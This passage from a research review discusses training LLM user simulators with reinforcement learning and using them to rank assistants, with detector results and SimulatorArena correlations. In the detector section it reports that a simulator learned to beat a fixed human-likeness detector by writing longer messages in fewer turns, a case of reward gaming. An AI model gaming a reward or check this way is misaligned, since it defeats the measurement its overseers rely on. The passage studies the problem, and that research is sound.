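Here $q$ is 1 if the conversation avoids the basic faults and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the share of the information conveyed. The term $n$ is 1 if a detector classifies the user's messages as human and 0 otherwise. The term $e$ gives a small bonus for ending at the right time and a small penalty for ending too early. The simulator receives only a vague version of the goal, so it can't get a high $c$ by copying its instructions.

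The detector works like the second network in adversarial imitation, and the researchers retrain it every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. When they tried a fixed detector, the simulator learned to get past it by writing longer messages in fewer turns. In the final test, 71.8 per cent of conversations passed as human after training with the retrained detector, compared with 11.3 per cent with the fixed detector and 42.0 per cent with no reward for naturalness.

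Even so, reinforcement learning may have made UserLM-2.0 less humanlike than the clone it started from. A detector trained specifically to recognise each simulator gave the clone's conversations an average 25 per cent probability of being human, and UserLM-2.0's 9 per cent. A general detector's figure fell from 51 to 36 per cent. Only the third detector, a commercial product, gave UserLM-2.0 a higher figure than the clone, 59 per cent compared with 51. The overall pass rate still rose slightly because a conversation had to pass only one of the three detectors. As with planning from a clone, the extra training improved the behaviour that the reward measured but made other behaviour less like people's.

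### Other uses of reinforcement learning

Several other 2026 projects moved beyond predicting one recorded message at a time. *TRACER* (2026) fine-tunes a simulator on real dialogues, then lets it talk to a fixed assistant and rewards conversations that unfold similarly to the human one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* that a person could have replied in many ways. They reward any reply that a language-model judge can't distinguish from the real user's, even if it differs from the recorded one.

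Phan and colleagues' simulator, MIMESIS, also learns from conversations in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the answer. Trivedi and colleagues instead had to generate inner speech from observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning then teaches MIMESIS 13 kinds of difficult behaviour found in such conversations, including gradually changing the requirements and refusing to clarify a request. The reward covers how and when the simulator shows a chosen behaviour, so it doesn't by itself teach the simulator how often real users behave that way.

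Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points across eight environments and nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with prompted GPT-5.5. They scored higher with all nine simulators. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also found that assistants trained with its learned simulators met more requirements than assistants trained with a prompted one. Both results agree with Suh and colleagues' findings, but the scores came from automatic tests, not people.

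### Ranking assistants

A simulator that makes every task too easy could still rank assistants correctly, for example if it adds 14 percentage points to every assistant's success rate. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest evidence for using simulators to rank assistants. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents and then rated them. All the simulators were prompted, so the study provides no evidence about cloned users.

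For each task, the researchers compared human and simulated ratings across 27 groups of conversations. Each group combined one assistant with one level of problem difficulty in maths tutoring, or with one document type in document writing. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. A simulator with an ordinary prompt reached 0.61 in maths tutoring and 0.55 in document writing. Adding a profile of the individual user, such as the typical length of their messages and how they gave feedback, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

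GPT-4o rated the simulated conversations. When it rated the real ones, its correlations with the human ratings were 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in document writing, so replacing the person with a simulator lowered the correlation relatively little in tutoring and more in document writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, while a human one cost $5.33 in tutoring and $6.50 in document writing.

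These correlations may be somewhat inflated. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the real conversation the simulator was meant to replace. If a bad tutor made a student ask for repeated explanations, the profile could record this as the student's habit and carry information about the tutor into the simulation. The groups also differ in difficulty, so some of the correlation could arise just because hard problems lead to worse ratings with every tutor.

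In document writing, people gave all the assistants similar ratings except for two weak models from the Phi-3 family. When Dou and colleagues later used their best simulator to rate 18 assistants on this task, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for interaction quality, and a Phi-3 model scored 5.57. The simulator can identify the weak model, but the study doesn't show that people would agree with its ranking of the other 17.

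An easy simulator can also get the order wrong if it hides a skill that only some assistants have. Suppose assistant A solves 80 per cent of tasks when the user gives every detail. When a detail is missing, it asks for it and solves 70 per cent. Assistant B solves 84 per cent of complete requests, but it guesses missing details and solves only 30 per cent of incomplete ones. If people leave something out half the time, the success rates are

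$$A: \tfrac{1}{2}(80 + 70) = 75\%, \qquad B: \tfrac{1}{2}(84 + 30) = 57\%$$

A simulated user who always gives every detail puts B ahead, by 84 to 80 per cent.

A simulator's errors could plausibly depend on which assistant it is talking to. Teja and colleagues found that the same simulator kept to its goal much better with some styles of reply than with others, so it could penalise an assistant for its style. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the plain role-player rated the assistant it had trained 20 points above the untrained one, but people couldn't tell which was better.

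The assistants Dou and colleagues tested had not been trained with the simulator used to evaluate them, and several differed greatly in ability. Prompted simulators seem useful for roughly ranking assistants under those conditions. They are much less reliable for choosing between similar assistants, for evaluating one trained with a simulator, or for estimating how often an assistant will succeed with real users. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds.
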